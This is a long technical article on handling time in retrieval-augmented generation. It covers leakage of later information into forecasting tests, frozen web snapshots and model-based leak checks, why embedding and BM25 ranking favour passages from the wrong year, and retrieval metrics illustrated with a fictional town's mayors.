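$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In the test, gpt-oss-120b made forecasts for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. It scored 0.244 without any documents and 0.242 with only the pages rated 0, an average of 73.5 per question. With only the pages rated 3 or 4, an average of 4.8 per question, it scored 0.108.

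That drop exaggerates the effect on a typical question. The researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and they gave the model only the leaking pages. The same model did the scoring and the forecasting, so it could have misread a page the same way both times.

The percentages of questions in the table are high partly because the researchers looked at about 100 pages for each one. Most RAG systems read far fewer. However, Tao and colleagues found serious problems with only 12 to 16 results per question. They repeated earlier searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, with and without each service's date filter:

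| Search service | Results with later information: no filter | Date filter | Questions whose outcome the results revealed: no filter | Date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 42% | 18% | 87% | 60% |
| Exa | 31% | 27% | 90% | 92% |
| Serper | 32% | 17% | 73% | 43% |

As a control, the same judge examined results saved before the outcomes were known. It flagged 3% of those results and 10% of the questions, so some of the cases in the table are probably false alarms. Exa removed every page dated after the cutoff but let undated pages through, which made up 61% of what remained. Serper, which supplies Google's results, still returned some pages dated after the cutoff. Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sport and culture. A page about a match soon shows the final score, so questions on other subjects may leak less.

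### What this means for questions about now

A new fact on a page with an old date is a failure in a forecasting test, but it may be just what someone asking about the present needs. If a user asked today whether Finland belongs to NATO, the page marked as last updated in 2020 would have the right answer. A filter that kept only pages dated within the past two years would remove it.

For questions about current facts, the audit shows only that page dates are unreliable. Its figure of a third doesn't measure the share of RAG answers that would be wrong. El Lahib and colleagues didn't measure how often old text appears under a new date or how many useful pages a filter removes, which are the errors most likely to affect the resident asking who the mayor is.

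### Searching saved copies

The surest way to exclude later text is to search a frozen snapshot, a collection of pages that a crawler saved before the cutoff. *FutureSim* (2026), another forecasting test, uses 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources and releases them day by day as the simulated date advances. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines about 20.1 million saved news pages with old revisions of 684 Wikipedia articles. It filters the saved pages by the date they were captured, so it doesn't rely on the dates printed on them.

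The main drawback is limited coverage. In tests with eight models, Wang, Wang and Deng found that the archive alone improved forecasts about four fifths as much as the archive and the live web together. It helped much less in technology, health and culture, where the deciding facts are often on the websites of companies and regulators. Public archives have gaps too. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that the Wayback Machine returns errors for pages it never saved and limits how quickly programs can request the ones it did save.

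Somebody also has to save the pages at the right time. Tao and colleagues paid only about $130 for the 14,377 search requests in their two-week collection, but no one can collect results for a week that has passed.

Saved pages also don't restore the search rankings of the time. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, and the search prominently returned results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering agents, used a snapshot service that returned none of 1,100 items from after their cutoffs. The service's ranking still slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent later, about as much as live search did. Wang, Wang and Deng avoided this by ranking with BM25 and taking its word statistics only from documents before the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest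 such simple methods or older embedding models, but warn that these may retrieve much worse results.

### Checking the text and blocking pages

The alternative is to search the live web and have a language model check each result for later facts. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OracleProto* with four models and 300 forecasting questions. The models scored 41 to 45 out of 100 without retrieval and 72 or 73 with a date filter, but only 56 to 61 when a second model also checked the text. Few later facts got past the check. In a separate audit of 10,000 results that had passed it, a model flagged 137, and people confirmed that all of them contained later facts. They found none in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results.

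However, the check kept only 40% to 43% of the results. It also removed legitimate material such as schedules for future events, so blocking leaks did not cause all of the fall in scores.

The information given to the checking model affects what it removes. Chai and colleagues gave theirs the question and the correct answer, which can lead it to block a genuine prediction that turned out to be right. For example, it blocked an award-nomination forecast made two days before the announcement. Wang, Wang and Deng gave their checking model neither the question nor the answer and told it to withhold any page whose timing was unclear. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages.

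Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combines four defences against information from after the forecast date. The search engine first applies a date filter, which removes many pages that are obviously too new before they need checking. A small language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checks the remaining results for later information. The third defence cuts off data such as share prices at the forecast date. The fourth blocks any web address in the question or its rules that might show the outcome. Blocking addresses takes almost no work, but it only works for pages known in advance.

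To test Gemini's check of the text, Murphy had another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, review 2,272 search results. Grok judged that 341 contained later information, of which Gemini had caught 320. The 21 it missed were only 1.5% of the results that got through, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. Gemini had also removed 577 results that Grok considered clean, almost two thirds of all its removals.

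No person checked these verdicts, and both models made mistakes. Gemini rejected a page about the usual weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025, a date after the cutoff. Grok flagged a page about Ethiopia because of a link with a later date in its title. Murphy expects a stronger model to make fewer such errors, at a higher price. The third layer can also let in later information, because statistical agencies revise old figures and a value for last March may include a correction from June.

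All of these methods keep new facts out of old results. A system that answers questions about the present has to avoid treating old facts as current. A recent capture date doesn't show that an article is recent, because a crawler can save a ten-year-old article today. Comparing saved copies could help. If the modification date of the Larkhaven bridge story changed to 2026 but the sentence about Brandt had not changed since 2014, a program could keep the 2014 date for that sentence.

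## Why similarity ranking returns text from the wrong year

Storing the right date with every passage doesn't help if the ranking doesn't use it. An archive often contains nearly identical passages from different years, and small, incidental differences in wording then determine which one ranks first.

### Three reports on the same fair

Suppose the mayor of Larkhaven opens an autumn fair every year and the local paper reports it in much the same way each time. The table gives BM25 scores for three of these reports and for a story about a library. The scores are based on the same constants and average passage length as the earlier example, and on a hypothetical archive of 100,000 passages, of which 20,000 contain "Larkhaven", 5,000 contain "2016" and 2,000 contain "mayor".

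| Published | Passage | "Who is the mayor of Larkhaven?" | "Who was the mayor of Larkhaven in 2016?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | "Ada Brandt, mayor of Larkhaven, opened the 2016 autumn fair on Saturday." | 6.39 | 9.86 |
| 2021 | "Tomas Oduya, mayor of Larkhaven, opened the 2021 autumn fair on Saturday." | 6.39 | 6.39 |
| 2026 | "Irene Vasko, mayor of Larkhaven, opened the 2026 autumn fair on Saturday afternoon." | 6.23 | 6.23 |
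| 2021 | "Tomas Oduya, mayor of Larkhaven, reopened the library that a flood had closed in 2016." | 5.93 | 9.14 |

The two outdated fair reports tie for first place on the question about the present. The current report ranks below them only because it contains the extra word "afternoon".

The dated question works better because "2016" is a fairly rare word and one fair report contains it. But the library story also contains it and comes a close second, although it names the wrong mayor. Newspapers seldom print the year when they report last Saturday's events, and without "2016" in its text, the fair report from that year would score 6.57 and rank below the library story. When Agarwal and colleagues built TempoRAG, they excluded months and years from the count of shared words because those words were matching the wrong passages.

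Embedding similarity scores seldom tie exactly, but the differences between them can be just as arbitrary. The fair reports from 2016 and 2021 share nine of their twelve words, so their cosine similarities with the question about 2016 might be 0.81 and 0.80. For the question about the present, the 2021 passage that begins "Tomas Oduya is the mayor of Larkhaven" might score 0.86, and the 2025 passage about Vasko taking the oath only 0.79. These invented figures illustrate how a passage from the wrong year can outscore one from the right year because its wording is closer to the question.

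Agarwal and colleagues measured how often retrieval returns text from the wrong period in a collection of short, similar passages about office-holders, chief executives and winners. They counted a top result as from the right period if its date was within two years of the year in the question, or within three years of 1 October 2025 for a question about the present. On the 193 questions about held-out subjects, standard retrieval failed this check 40% of the time, even though a cross-encoder had reordered the results. A collection with more varied writing would probably have fewer such errors.

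Repeated wording causes the same confusion in real documents. *ChunQiuTR* (2026) tests retrieval on ancient Chinese annals, which record events month by month and reuse stock phrases in neighbouring months. In the two errors the paper examines closely, these phrases pushed the right passage out of first place but left it in the top five. Near-ties are therefore most harmful when the system retrieves only the top few passages.

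### Training on subjects

An embedding model learns the distinctions its training examples require. If most of the wrong passages in training are about other subjects, the model can recognise them without using the year. *TEMPS* (Hassani, Romero and colleagues, 2026) points out that the language encoders underneath these models were not trained to distinguish between times either.

*Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026) gives an example. For a question about when the Golden State Warriors had won the Finals "as of 2018", the embedding model Contriever returned general descriptions of the NBA Finals. A version trained to take time into account returned documents about the 2018 Finals.

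The best evidence that training is a cause is that different training improves the results. TSContriever is a version of Contriever trained further on questions in which only the time expression had been altered, so that a passage that answered the original question no longer answered the altered one. Hassani and colleagues report that, on a test made of similar passages about different periods, the top result was relevant for 17.7% of questions with Contriever and 58.6% with TSContriever. The gain might be smaller elsewhere, because TSContriever was trained for this test, but it shows that a model can learn to separate periods while still comparing one embedding with another.

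Contriever dates from 2021, and some newer models do well on this test without special training. In *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the general-purpose embedding model BGE-M3 placed a relevant passage in the top three for 79.6% of the questions, compared with 46.5% for the older SentenceBERT and 3.2% for BM25. Results for older models may therefore exaggerate how badly a current system would do.

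The period of a retriever's training text also seems to matter. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* blended a retriever tuned to 2018 with one tuned to 2021 and tested different proportions on standard collections. The 2018 version alone gave the best results on older collections, such as MS MARCO, while Climate-FEVER, from 2020, did best with a 70% weight on the 2021 version.

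### Numbers in embeddings

A question about 2016 and a sentence about the years "from 2012 to 2018" have no number in common. To connect them, a retriever would need to account for 2016 falling between 2012 and 2018.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embeddings preserve this kind of information. Its 1,000 finance questions each had two possible answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model passed if its embedding of the question was closer to the correct answer than to the wrong one. The researchers tested 13 models and repeated the test with the numbers in 17 other formats, including decimals, percentages and integers of different lengths.

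The embedding models averaged 54% accuracy, while guessing would give 50%. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and those based on smaller encoders averaged 51%. The best single result was 74.2%, by NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.8. On four-digit integers, the format of a year, the average was 50.0% and the best model reached only 52.3%.

In another experiment, Deng and colleagues inserted every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into one long sentence about a shareholding and compared the embeddings of versions with consecutive numbers. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the cosine similarities were close to 1, producing near-ties like those in the fair reports. Embeddings of the numbers alone were easier to tell apart. Models also generally did better on the main test when the researchers shortened the questions to forms such as "Which number is above 200?". Apparently, the embedding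 of a full sentence mostly reflects the other words and retains little information about the number.

The researchers deliberately left out dates, and every question asked for a comparison such as "above" or "below". The results are therefore more relevant to questions such as "Who was mayor before 2018?" and to passages that give a range of years. Matching a question about 2016 to a passage that contains "2016" is easier because it needs only an exact match, so the results don't show that embeddings are useless for handling years.

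One suspected cause is that models split long numbers into pieces. The language model Gemma 3, for example, reads 2034 as four separate digits. But when Deng and colleagues spelled the numbers out in words, which avoids much of this splitting, most models improved only slightly. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from tests of 20 language models on date problems in five languages. In languages with plenty of training text, such as English, how regularly a model's internal representations placed the years in order predicted errors better than splitting did. Splitting mattered more in languages with little training text, such as Hausa. These models write text, so the result is only indirect evidence about retrievers.

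Some years are also harder to tell apart than others. *The Other Mind* (2025) compared embeddings of every year from 1525 to 2524, using three recent models. Years in the distant past were bunched together, as were years in the distant future. The paper suggests that future years have few documented events to distinguish them. Two years may therefore be harder to separate in a history archive than in a collection of recent news.

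### What happens when only the date changes

The most direct test would change only the year in a question and count how often the top passage changed. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *MRAG*. They varied the date in a passage from 1958 to 1965 and the wording of the question between "before", "after" and "as of", then recorded the similarity scores.

In tests, Contriever and two rerankers, MiniLM and one based on Gemma, all gave the highest score when the question and the passage had the same year. Contriever was less sensitive to the year than MiniLM, but neither distinguished well between "before" and "after". The Gemma reranker handled "after" fairly well but scored passages with earlier dates too low when the question used "before" or "as of".

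Two other results would matter in a news archive. Passages without a date scored even lower than passages with an irrelevant one, so reports that mention only "Saturday" would score poorly. Passages with the right day and month but the wrong year scored unusually high, so a report from 12 May 2019 could rank highly for a question about 12 May 2014.

Exact matching fails when the question names a different year from the passage that answers it. Zhang and colleagues had people rewrite the time condition in existing questions so that the answer stayed the same but the dates no longer matched the text. For one set of questions, they retrieved passages with Contriever and reordered them with the Gemma reranker. A passage that people had marked as containing the answer came first for 45.0% of the original questions, but only 20.3% of the rewritten ones. Both figures are probably too low, because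 people marked at most two passages per question, but that doesn't explain the drop.

One rewritten question asked which two teammates had hit the most home runs in a season "as of 1988". The Gemma reranker gave the top rank to a passage that mentioned 1988 but was about a father and son, Bobby and Barry Bonds. The right passage described a record from 1961 that still stood in 1988.

Hassani and colleagues examined 4,306 questions from TempReason, a test of reasoning about time, that each contained a year. For 48% of them, the right passage contained no year from the period in the question. Even a program that matched years perfectly would not find those passages by date, nor would a user who added the year to the search.

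### A day in a year

Hassani and colleagues also object to cosine similarity itself, because it gives the same result in both directions:

$$\cos(\vec a,\vec b)=\cos(\vec b,\vec a)$$

Whether a passage fully answers a question about time can depend on which of their periods contains the other. A passage stating that Brandt was mayor throughout 2016 answers a question about who was mayor on 12 May 2016. But a passage stating that Brandt was mayor on 1 February 2018 gives only half the answer to "Who was the mayor in 2018?", because Oduya took over in March. The first passage covers the whole period in the question, while the second covers only one day of it. A symmetric similarity score doesn't distinguish these cases, because it stays the same when the question's and passage's periods are swapped. A score that measures how much the two periods overlap has the same problem.

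The argument holds for two fixed embeddings, but a retriever can embed the same phrase differently in a question than in a passage. Karpukhin and colleagues used separate networks for questions and passages, and the embedding model in TempoRAG requires a special prefix on every question. Such a system could therefore learn that a day and a year have different roles, although ordinary training does little to encourage this.

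Hassani and colleagues built TEMPS, a system that combines a score that depends on direction with a learned representation of time. As a control, they kept the scoring formula but took the dates from SUTime. The control ranked passages worse than ordinary embeddings on two of their three tests. The quality of the representation therefore seems to matter more than whether the score depends on direction.

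### Present in the embedding but small in the score

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this by finding a clear record of time in embeddings. The researchers used State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019. They paired a few early speeches with late ones, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and added up the differences. The sum gave a direction in the embedding space that ran from one end of the period to the other. They then sorted all the speeches by their position along it.

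Kendall's tau measures how closely this order matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. The model voyage-lite-01 scored 0.79 on all the speeches, while OpenAI's older ada-002 scored 0.59. On speeches by Republican presidents, voyage-lite-01 scored 0.87, which means that more than 93% of pairs were in the right order. The method also worked on newspaper reports from May 2020 to October 2025, and did much better with early and late examples than with examples assigned at random.

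The result is compatible with poor ranking because the method reads one chosen direction, while cosine similarity adds up all of them. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and one direction represents time. If $t_q$ and $t_d$ are the positions of the question and the passage along it, then

$$\cos(\vec q,\vec d)=s+t_q\,t_d$$

where $s$ is the contribution of everything else, mostly subject and wording. Let the position be 0.1 for a question or passage about 2016 and −0.1 for a passage about 2021. For a question about 2016, a right passage with $s=0.80$ scores 0.80 + 0.01 = 0.81. A wrong passage with slightly closer wording and $s=0.83$ scores 0.83 − 0.01 = 0.82 and ranks first. Anyone who looked only at the time direction would separate the two passages perfectly. The cosine multiplies the two small numbers, so a signal of 0.1 in each embedding adds only 0.01 to the score.

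The texts were also much easier to date than two reports on the same fair. A presidential speech is long and full of the concerns of its year. For the newspaper reports, Feuerstein and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the articles from each day, which reduces the influence of any single story. They suggest that the direction they found may largely reflect changes in subject and vocabulary. The direction worked for dates between the chosen examples but failed for dates outside them, as one would expect if it tracked the news of a particular period. However, some signal remained in preliminary tests when they hid years, events and people's names.

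This means some of the information needed to add time to a ranking is already there, but an ordinary search may not use it.

### More old text than new

When passages have nearly equal scores, the top result is also more likely to come from the period with the most passages, which in the Larkhaven archive is the time before Vasko. Suppose 80 passages fit the question equally well, 70 from earlier terms and 10 from Vasko's, and chance differences in wording spread their scores with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of the 70 will on average score about 0.017 higher than the best of the 10. Scoring every passage from Vasko's term 0.01 higher, because it is from the right period, would not close that gap.

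Web search may add a bias toward older pages. Unlike BM25 and cosine similarity, web search engines also consider the links that lead to a page, and an older page has had more time to collect them. The evidence for this cause is weaker than for the others, and its effect must vary, because a new page on a major news site can quickly attract more links than an obscure page gathers in ten years.

### Independent editions and amended versions

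Near-ties are much less of a problem when each document has distinctive content. A debate on a particular bill, for example, has enough detail to identify its date indirectly. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026) tested retrieval on French parliamentary debates from 1870 to 1940. For 897 questions that needed only one passage, the top ten results included the right passage in 76.4% of cases and at least one passage from the right day in 86.2%. In over 40% of the misses, the top ten still included another passage from the right day.

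Laws, company policies and university regulations change through amendments. Nam and colleagues distinguish such documents from those that appear as independent editions, such as yearly rankings. An amended rule keeps most of its old text. For example, one version might allow refunds within 30 days of purchase and the next within 14, with every other sentence unchanged.

The researchers used a language model to create 12,000 questions in Korean about such rules, along with successive versions of the documents. They then used a BGE embedding model to measure how similar the candidate documents were. The average similarity was between 0.61 and 0.73 in their four subject areas, compared with 0.34 to 0.58 in five other tests of questions about time. Methods that do well on yearly editions may therefore struggle with amended rules.

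Choosing the newest version of a rule doesn't always help, because an older version can still apply to some people. For example, if students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation requirements, someone asking today about a student who enrolled in 2020 needs the old requirements.

Nam and colleagues found that adding a date to the search text made the results worse. They scored the top five results with nDCG@5, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top. BM25's score fell from 0.209 to 0.149, and BGE-M3's from 0.178 to 0.135. This is probably because the date in a question seldom matches the date the relevant rule took effect, so adding it moves other documents up the ranking.

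Confusion between versions caused only part of the error. Even when the researchers used the correct dates to remove unsuitable candidates, BM25 reached only 0.332, so much of the remaining error must come from failing to find the right rule at all. The documents are artificial, and real regulations may give different figures.

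## Measuring whether the right passage is among the first few

When a system names the wrong mayor, either the retriever missed the right passage or the reader received it but didn't use it. To tell these apart, researchers score the retriever's ranked list before it reaches the reader. They collect questions for which people have marked the passages that contain the correct answer, called gold passages, and check where the retriever ranked those passages.

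### Four scores for one list

Take the question "Who was the mayor of Larkhaven in 2016?" and suppose the archive has three gold passages. One is the 2016 fair report, and another is the 2021 passage stating that Brandt held the office from 2012 to 2018. The third is a report from March 2018 on Brandt's farewell after six years as mayor. A retriever returns these five results and ranks the farewell report ninth:

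| Rank | Passage | Names Brandt | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2014 report on the harbour bridge | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2021 report on the library that a flood had closed in 2016 | No | No |
| 3 | 2016 report on the autumn fair | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2026 report on the autumn fair | No | No |
| 5 | 2021 passage on Oduya and Brandt | Yes | Yes |

Let $G$ be the set of gold passages and $R_k$ the first $k$ results. Three of the common scores only count how many gold passages are in $R_k$:

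$$\text{Precision@}k=\frac{|G\cap R_k|}{k}\qquad \text{Recall@}k=\frac{|G\cap R_k|}{|G|}\qquad \text{Hit@}k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |G\cap R_k|\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Two of the first five results are gold, so Precision@5 is 2/5. Recall@5 is 2/3 because the farewell report is missing, and Hit@5 is 1.

None of these scores would change if the two gold passages moved up to first and second place. The fourth score, nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain), would. It gives each gold passage a credit that shrinks with its rank $i$, then divides the total by the total for a perfect ordering:

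$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}\qquad \text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k}$$

Here $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 if the passage at rank $i$ is gold and 0 otherwise. The gold passages at ranks 3 and 5 contribute 0.50 and 0.39, for a total of 0.89. A perfect list would have all three gold passages at the top, for a total of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so nDCG@5 is 0.89 / 2.13 = 0.42.

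| k | Precision@k | Recall@k | Hit@k | nDCG@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.42 |

Researchers calculate each score for every question and then average the results. The most useful score depends on how many passages the questions need. One good passage is enough to name a mayor, so Hit@k works well there. A question about how the town's budget changed under three mayors needs several passages, but Hit@k would count it as a success even if the system retrieved only one of them.

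Papers don't use the names Recall@k and Hit@k consistently. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* defines Recall@k as the percentage of questions with at least one correct document in the first $k$, which is Hit@k. The two measures can differ widely. When Nam and colleagues tested the embedding model BGE-M3 on questions with several gold passages each, its Recall@5 was 0.528 and its Hit@5 was 0.853. Adding a time score to the ranking raised Hit@5 to 0.891 but lowered Recall@5 to 0.451.

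### The right name in the wrong passage

Marking gold passages takes a lot of work, so many researchers only check whether the text of the answer appears in the retrieved passages. Zhang and colleagues call this answer recall. Their evidence recall instead requires a passage from which people could work out the correct answer. Both are hit rates, because one suitable passage in the first $k$ is enough.

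The two measures score the first result in the Larkhaven list differently. Answer recall counts the bridge report as a success because it contains "Ada Brandt". That name happens to be right, but a report from 2014 can't show who was mayor in 2016. Answer recall is more misleading for the resident's question about the present, whose answer is Irene Vasko. Suppose the top result is a 2019 report in which Councillor Irene Vasko criticises Mayor Tomas Oduya's budget. It would count as a success because it contains Vasko's name, but a model that relied on it would answer Oduya.

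On the unaltered questions, Zhang and colleagues found that 45.0% of the top passages were ones annotators had marked, while 85.8% contained the answer text. The true share of good top passages lies between these figures, because the retriever sometimes found a good passage that the annotators hadn't marked.

### TempRALM and the turn of the year

*It's About Time* (Gade and Jetcheva, 2024) shows how much the choice of $k$ can hide. Gade and Jetcheva studied Atlas, a system that combines the retriever Contriever with the language model T5. They wanted a collection containing many versions of the same fact. They tried Wikipedia first, but its pages contained so much other text that it was hard to connect events with their dates. They then used a table of professional tennis results, turning each Grand Slam match from 1978 to 2019 into a short passage with the players, tournament, date and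 score. This gave 50,000 passages, each with its date stored alongside the text.

Their 128 test questions were about the 2019 tournaments and didn't name a year, as in "Who won the US Open Women's singles final?" The correct answer is the winner of the latest final before the question's date. The researchers made two copies of the test with the same answers, one with dates in 2019, such as 31 December, and one with dates in 2020, such as 1 January. Each question's text included its date, so for the 2019 copy a retriever could find the right passage by matching the year.

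The researchers also built TempRALM, a version of Atlas that adds a time score to the similarity score. If $t_q$ is the date of the question and $t_d$ the date of the passage, the time score is

$$\tau=\frac{\alpha}{t_q-t_d}$$

A match played a month before the question gets twelve times the time score of one played a year before, while matches from 20 and 21 years earlier get almost the same score. The program then rescales the time score $\tau$ so that its average and spread equal those of the similarity scores, and adds the two. It excludes any passage dated after the question. The constant $\alpha$ is meant to set the weight of the time score, but the rescaling as printed cancels it out. The formula is also undefined for a passage dated on the day of the question, because it divides by zero.

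TempRALM fetches more passages than it needs and keeps those with the highest combined scores, so it requires no new training of the retriever. These are the results after training on 64 example questions:

| System | Dates in the questions | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 2019 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 74.7% |
| Atlas | 2020 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 40.9% |
| TempRALM | 2019 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 75.8% |
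| TempRALM | 2020 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 68.4% |

With either set of dates, Atlas had the right passage among its first five results for about 81 of the 128 questions. It ranked that passage first for 69 questions with 2019 dates but only 31 with 2020 dates, as other passages moved ahead of it once the year no longer matched. Recall@5 alone would not have revealed this effect. Gade and Jetcheva don't list the passages that moved ahead, but the collection contains many nearly identical sentences about the same tournament in other years. The recall figures, which are really Hit@k, come from a single run, while the exact match figures are averages of five.

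Exact match for Atlas's answers fell by 34 points, even though Recall@5 stayed the same. The reader model may have relied mostly on the top result, or it may have used the matching year to choose among the passages. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Exact match was also higher than Recall@5 for the 2019 questions, so the reader answered some of them correctly without the right passage in the first five. It may have received more than five passages, found the same name in another match report, or guessed a frequent champion. The share of correct answers can therefore be higher than a retrieval score.

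The time score clearly helped with the 2020 questions. Its nine-point advantage in Recall@1 on the 2019 questions could be chance in a test this small. The test also suited the method, because the newest final was always the right one. TempRALM scores a passage by how close its date is to the day the question is asked, so if someone asked today about the winner in 2016, it would favour passages about recent winners.

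### From recall to correct answers

A simple calculation shows roughly what a retrieval score implies for answers. Let $R$ be the share of questions for which the reader receives the right passage, $a$ its accuracy on those questions and $b$ its accuracy on the rest. The overall accuracy is

$$A=R\,a+(1-R)\,b$$

Suppose the reader answers correctly 90% of the time with the right passage and 10% of the time without it. If the system passes on only the top result and $R$ is 0.24, as for Atlas with 2020 dates, then $A$ is 0.216 + 0.076, or about 29%. If it passes on five results and $R$ is 0.63, then $A$ is 0.567 + 0.037, or about 60%. Every ten points of recall add eight points of accuracy.

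Raising $k$ makes the results more likely to include the right passage, but the gains soon shrink. Going from one passage to five is often worthwhile. With one of the rerankers that Zhang and colleagues tested, the share of questions with a marked passage in the results rose from 26.0% at $k=1$ to 66.6% at $k=5$, and then only to 73.2% at $k=20$.

Meanwhile, $a$ doesn't stay at 90%. The tennis results show this, since the formula would give Atlas 60% for both sets of dates, but the real figures were 75% and 41%. In an archive where most matching passages are outdated, most of the added ones will be too, and some will mislead the reader. Suppose raising $k$ from 5 to 20 increases $R$ from 0.63 to 0.70. If the extra passages reduce the reader's accuracy from 90% to 82%, the system costs more to run and gives no more correct answers than before, and if accuracy falls below 82%, it gives fewer.

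Raising $k$ also doesn't help when the passage isn't among the retriever's first candidates. Recall is therefore worth measuring twice, once for the full set of candidates and once for the few passages that reach the reader. If the first figure is low, the search itself needs work. If only the second is low, as with the tennis questions, a better ordering may be enough. On the artificial legal rules that Nam and colleagues created, four standard retrievers placed a gold document among the first ten for only 28% to 30% of questions, so reordering those ten could not have fixed most of the failures.

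### Questions that need more than one period

Under Hit@k, a question counts as solved once a single good passage appears, which doesn't work for a question about change. *TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with many such questions. It contains 1,730 posts, averaging about 300 words, from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They cover 13 subjects, ranging from history and law to cryptocurrencies. One example in the paper is how block reorganisations, in which a cryptocurrency network replaces its most recent records, have changed since 2017.

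The annotators took gold passages from pages linked in the answers and from web pages that Google's Gemini suggested. They also searched for distractors, pages on the same subject that lacked the necessary information about time. DiVeR, a retrieval system designed for questions that require reasoning, had the highest nDCG@10 of the 12 systems tested, at 32.0 out of 100. BM25 scored 10.8.

The researchers added a measure called temporal coverage. If a question needs evidence from $M$ periods, then

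$$\text{TC@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}C_m(k)$$

where $C_m(k)$ is 1 if at least one of the first $k$ results has evidence about period $m$, and 0 otherwise. In the experiments $M$ was 2, an earlier period and a later one to compare it with, and GPT-4o judged which periods each document covered. For a question about how rents in Larkhaven changed between 2016 and 2026, ten excellent reports from 2026 would score only 0.5.

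Temporal coverage at ten results was 72.4% for ReasonIR, 71.4% for DiVeR and 32.8% for BM25. A question with evidence from only one of its two periods counts as half, so DiVeR could have missed at least one period in anywhere from 29% to 57% of the questions.

The nDCG figure is an average that weights every subject equally, so ten questions about the cryptocurrency IOTA count as much as 801 about history. The coverage figure seems to be averaged differently, since weighting DiVeR's results for the 13 subjects equally would give about 60%.

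A good score on a test about time also doesn't prove that a retriever handles time well. When Abdallah and colleagues removed the time expressions from the questions, DiVeR's nDCG@10 fell only from 32.0 to 29.9, and the other systems lost about two points on average. With only the time expressions left, DiVeR scored 17.7. Most of the score therefore came from matching the subject, although a long post may still contain clues to its period without the dates.

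Another of the paper's measures, temporal precision, can give a worse list a higher score. At each rank where the judge finds a temporally relevant document, the program calculates the share of documents up to that rank that are relevant, then averages those shares. A list whose only relevant document is in first place gets a perfect 1.0. If the fifth document is also relevant, the score drops to 0.7, the average of 1 and 2/5. DiVeR scored 62.0% on this measure, although the judge considered only 41.3% of its top ten documents relevant.

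The researchers then gave the retrieved documents to Llama 3 70B and had GPT-4o score its answers from 0 to 100:

| Documents given to the reader | Answer score |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3 |
| From BM25 | 73.8 |
| From the embedding model BGE | 74.8 |
| From DiVeR | 75.6 |
| All gold documents | 80.5 |

The better retrievers led to better answers, but all of them did worse than no retrieval. Abdallah and colleagues suspect that documents with incomplete evidence about time misled the reader. Even the gold documents added only 3.2 points. Llama may have seen many of these public posts in training, which would leave little for retrieval to add. In the formula above, $a$ and $b$ would then be almost equal, and even a large improvement in recall would barely change the answers. For a question about a mayor who took office after the training cutoff, $b$ is close to zero, so recall matters far more.

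### Missing and outdated gold labels

All these scores depend on the gold labels being complete and correct. Zhang and colleagues' annotators chose from the top 20 passages returned by one combination of retriever and reranker, and searched further only when none of the 20 was suitable. A different retriever that finds an equally good passage outside those 20 gets no credit for it, so its score is too low and the comparison favours the system that supplied the candidates.

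Labelling every passage that contains the answer text as gold, as Agarwal and colleagues did for TimeQA, causes the opposite error. A passage that has the right name but describes the wrong year then counts as gold. A date filter that correctly removes it loses recall and can look more harmful than it is.

The collection also has to contain passages that a retriever could confuse with the right one. If the Larkhaven archive contained only the 2025 passage, every retriever would find the current mayor. *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* notes that SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on the date, comes without documents, and that RealTimeQA, a set of news questions, has just one document per question. Neither includes versions of the same document from different dates, so the researchers had to build their own collection.

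Labels can also go out of date. Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, examined this with 203 programming questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. They collected the contents of ten code repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. For each version, a language model judged which documents supported the 640 key facts in the answers. Between the two dates, LangChain's own repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and its share of the supporting documents fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. Much of the material had moved to other repositories, so all but one of the facts still had support.

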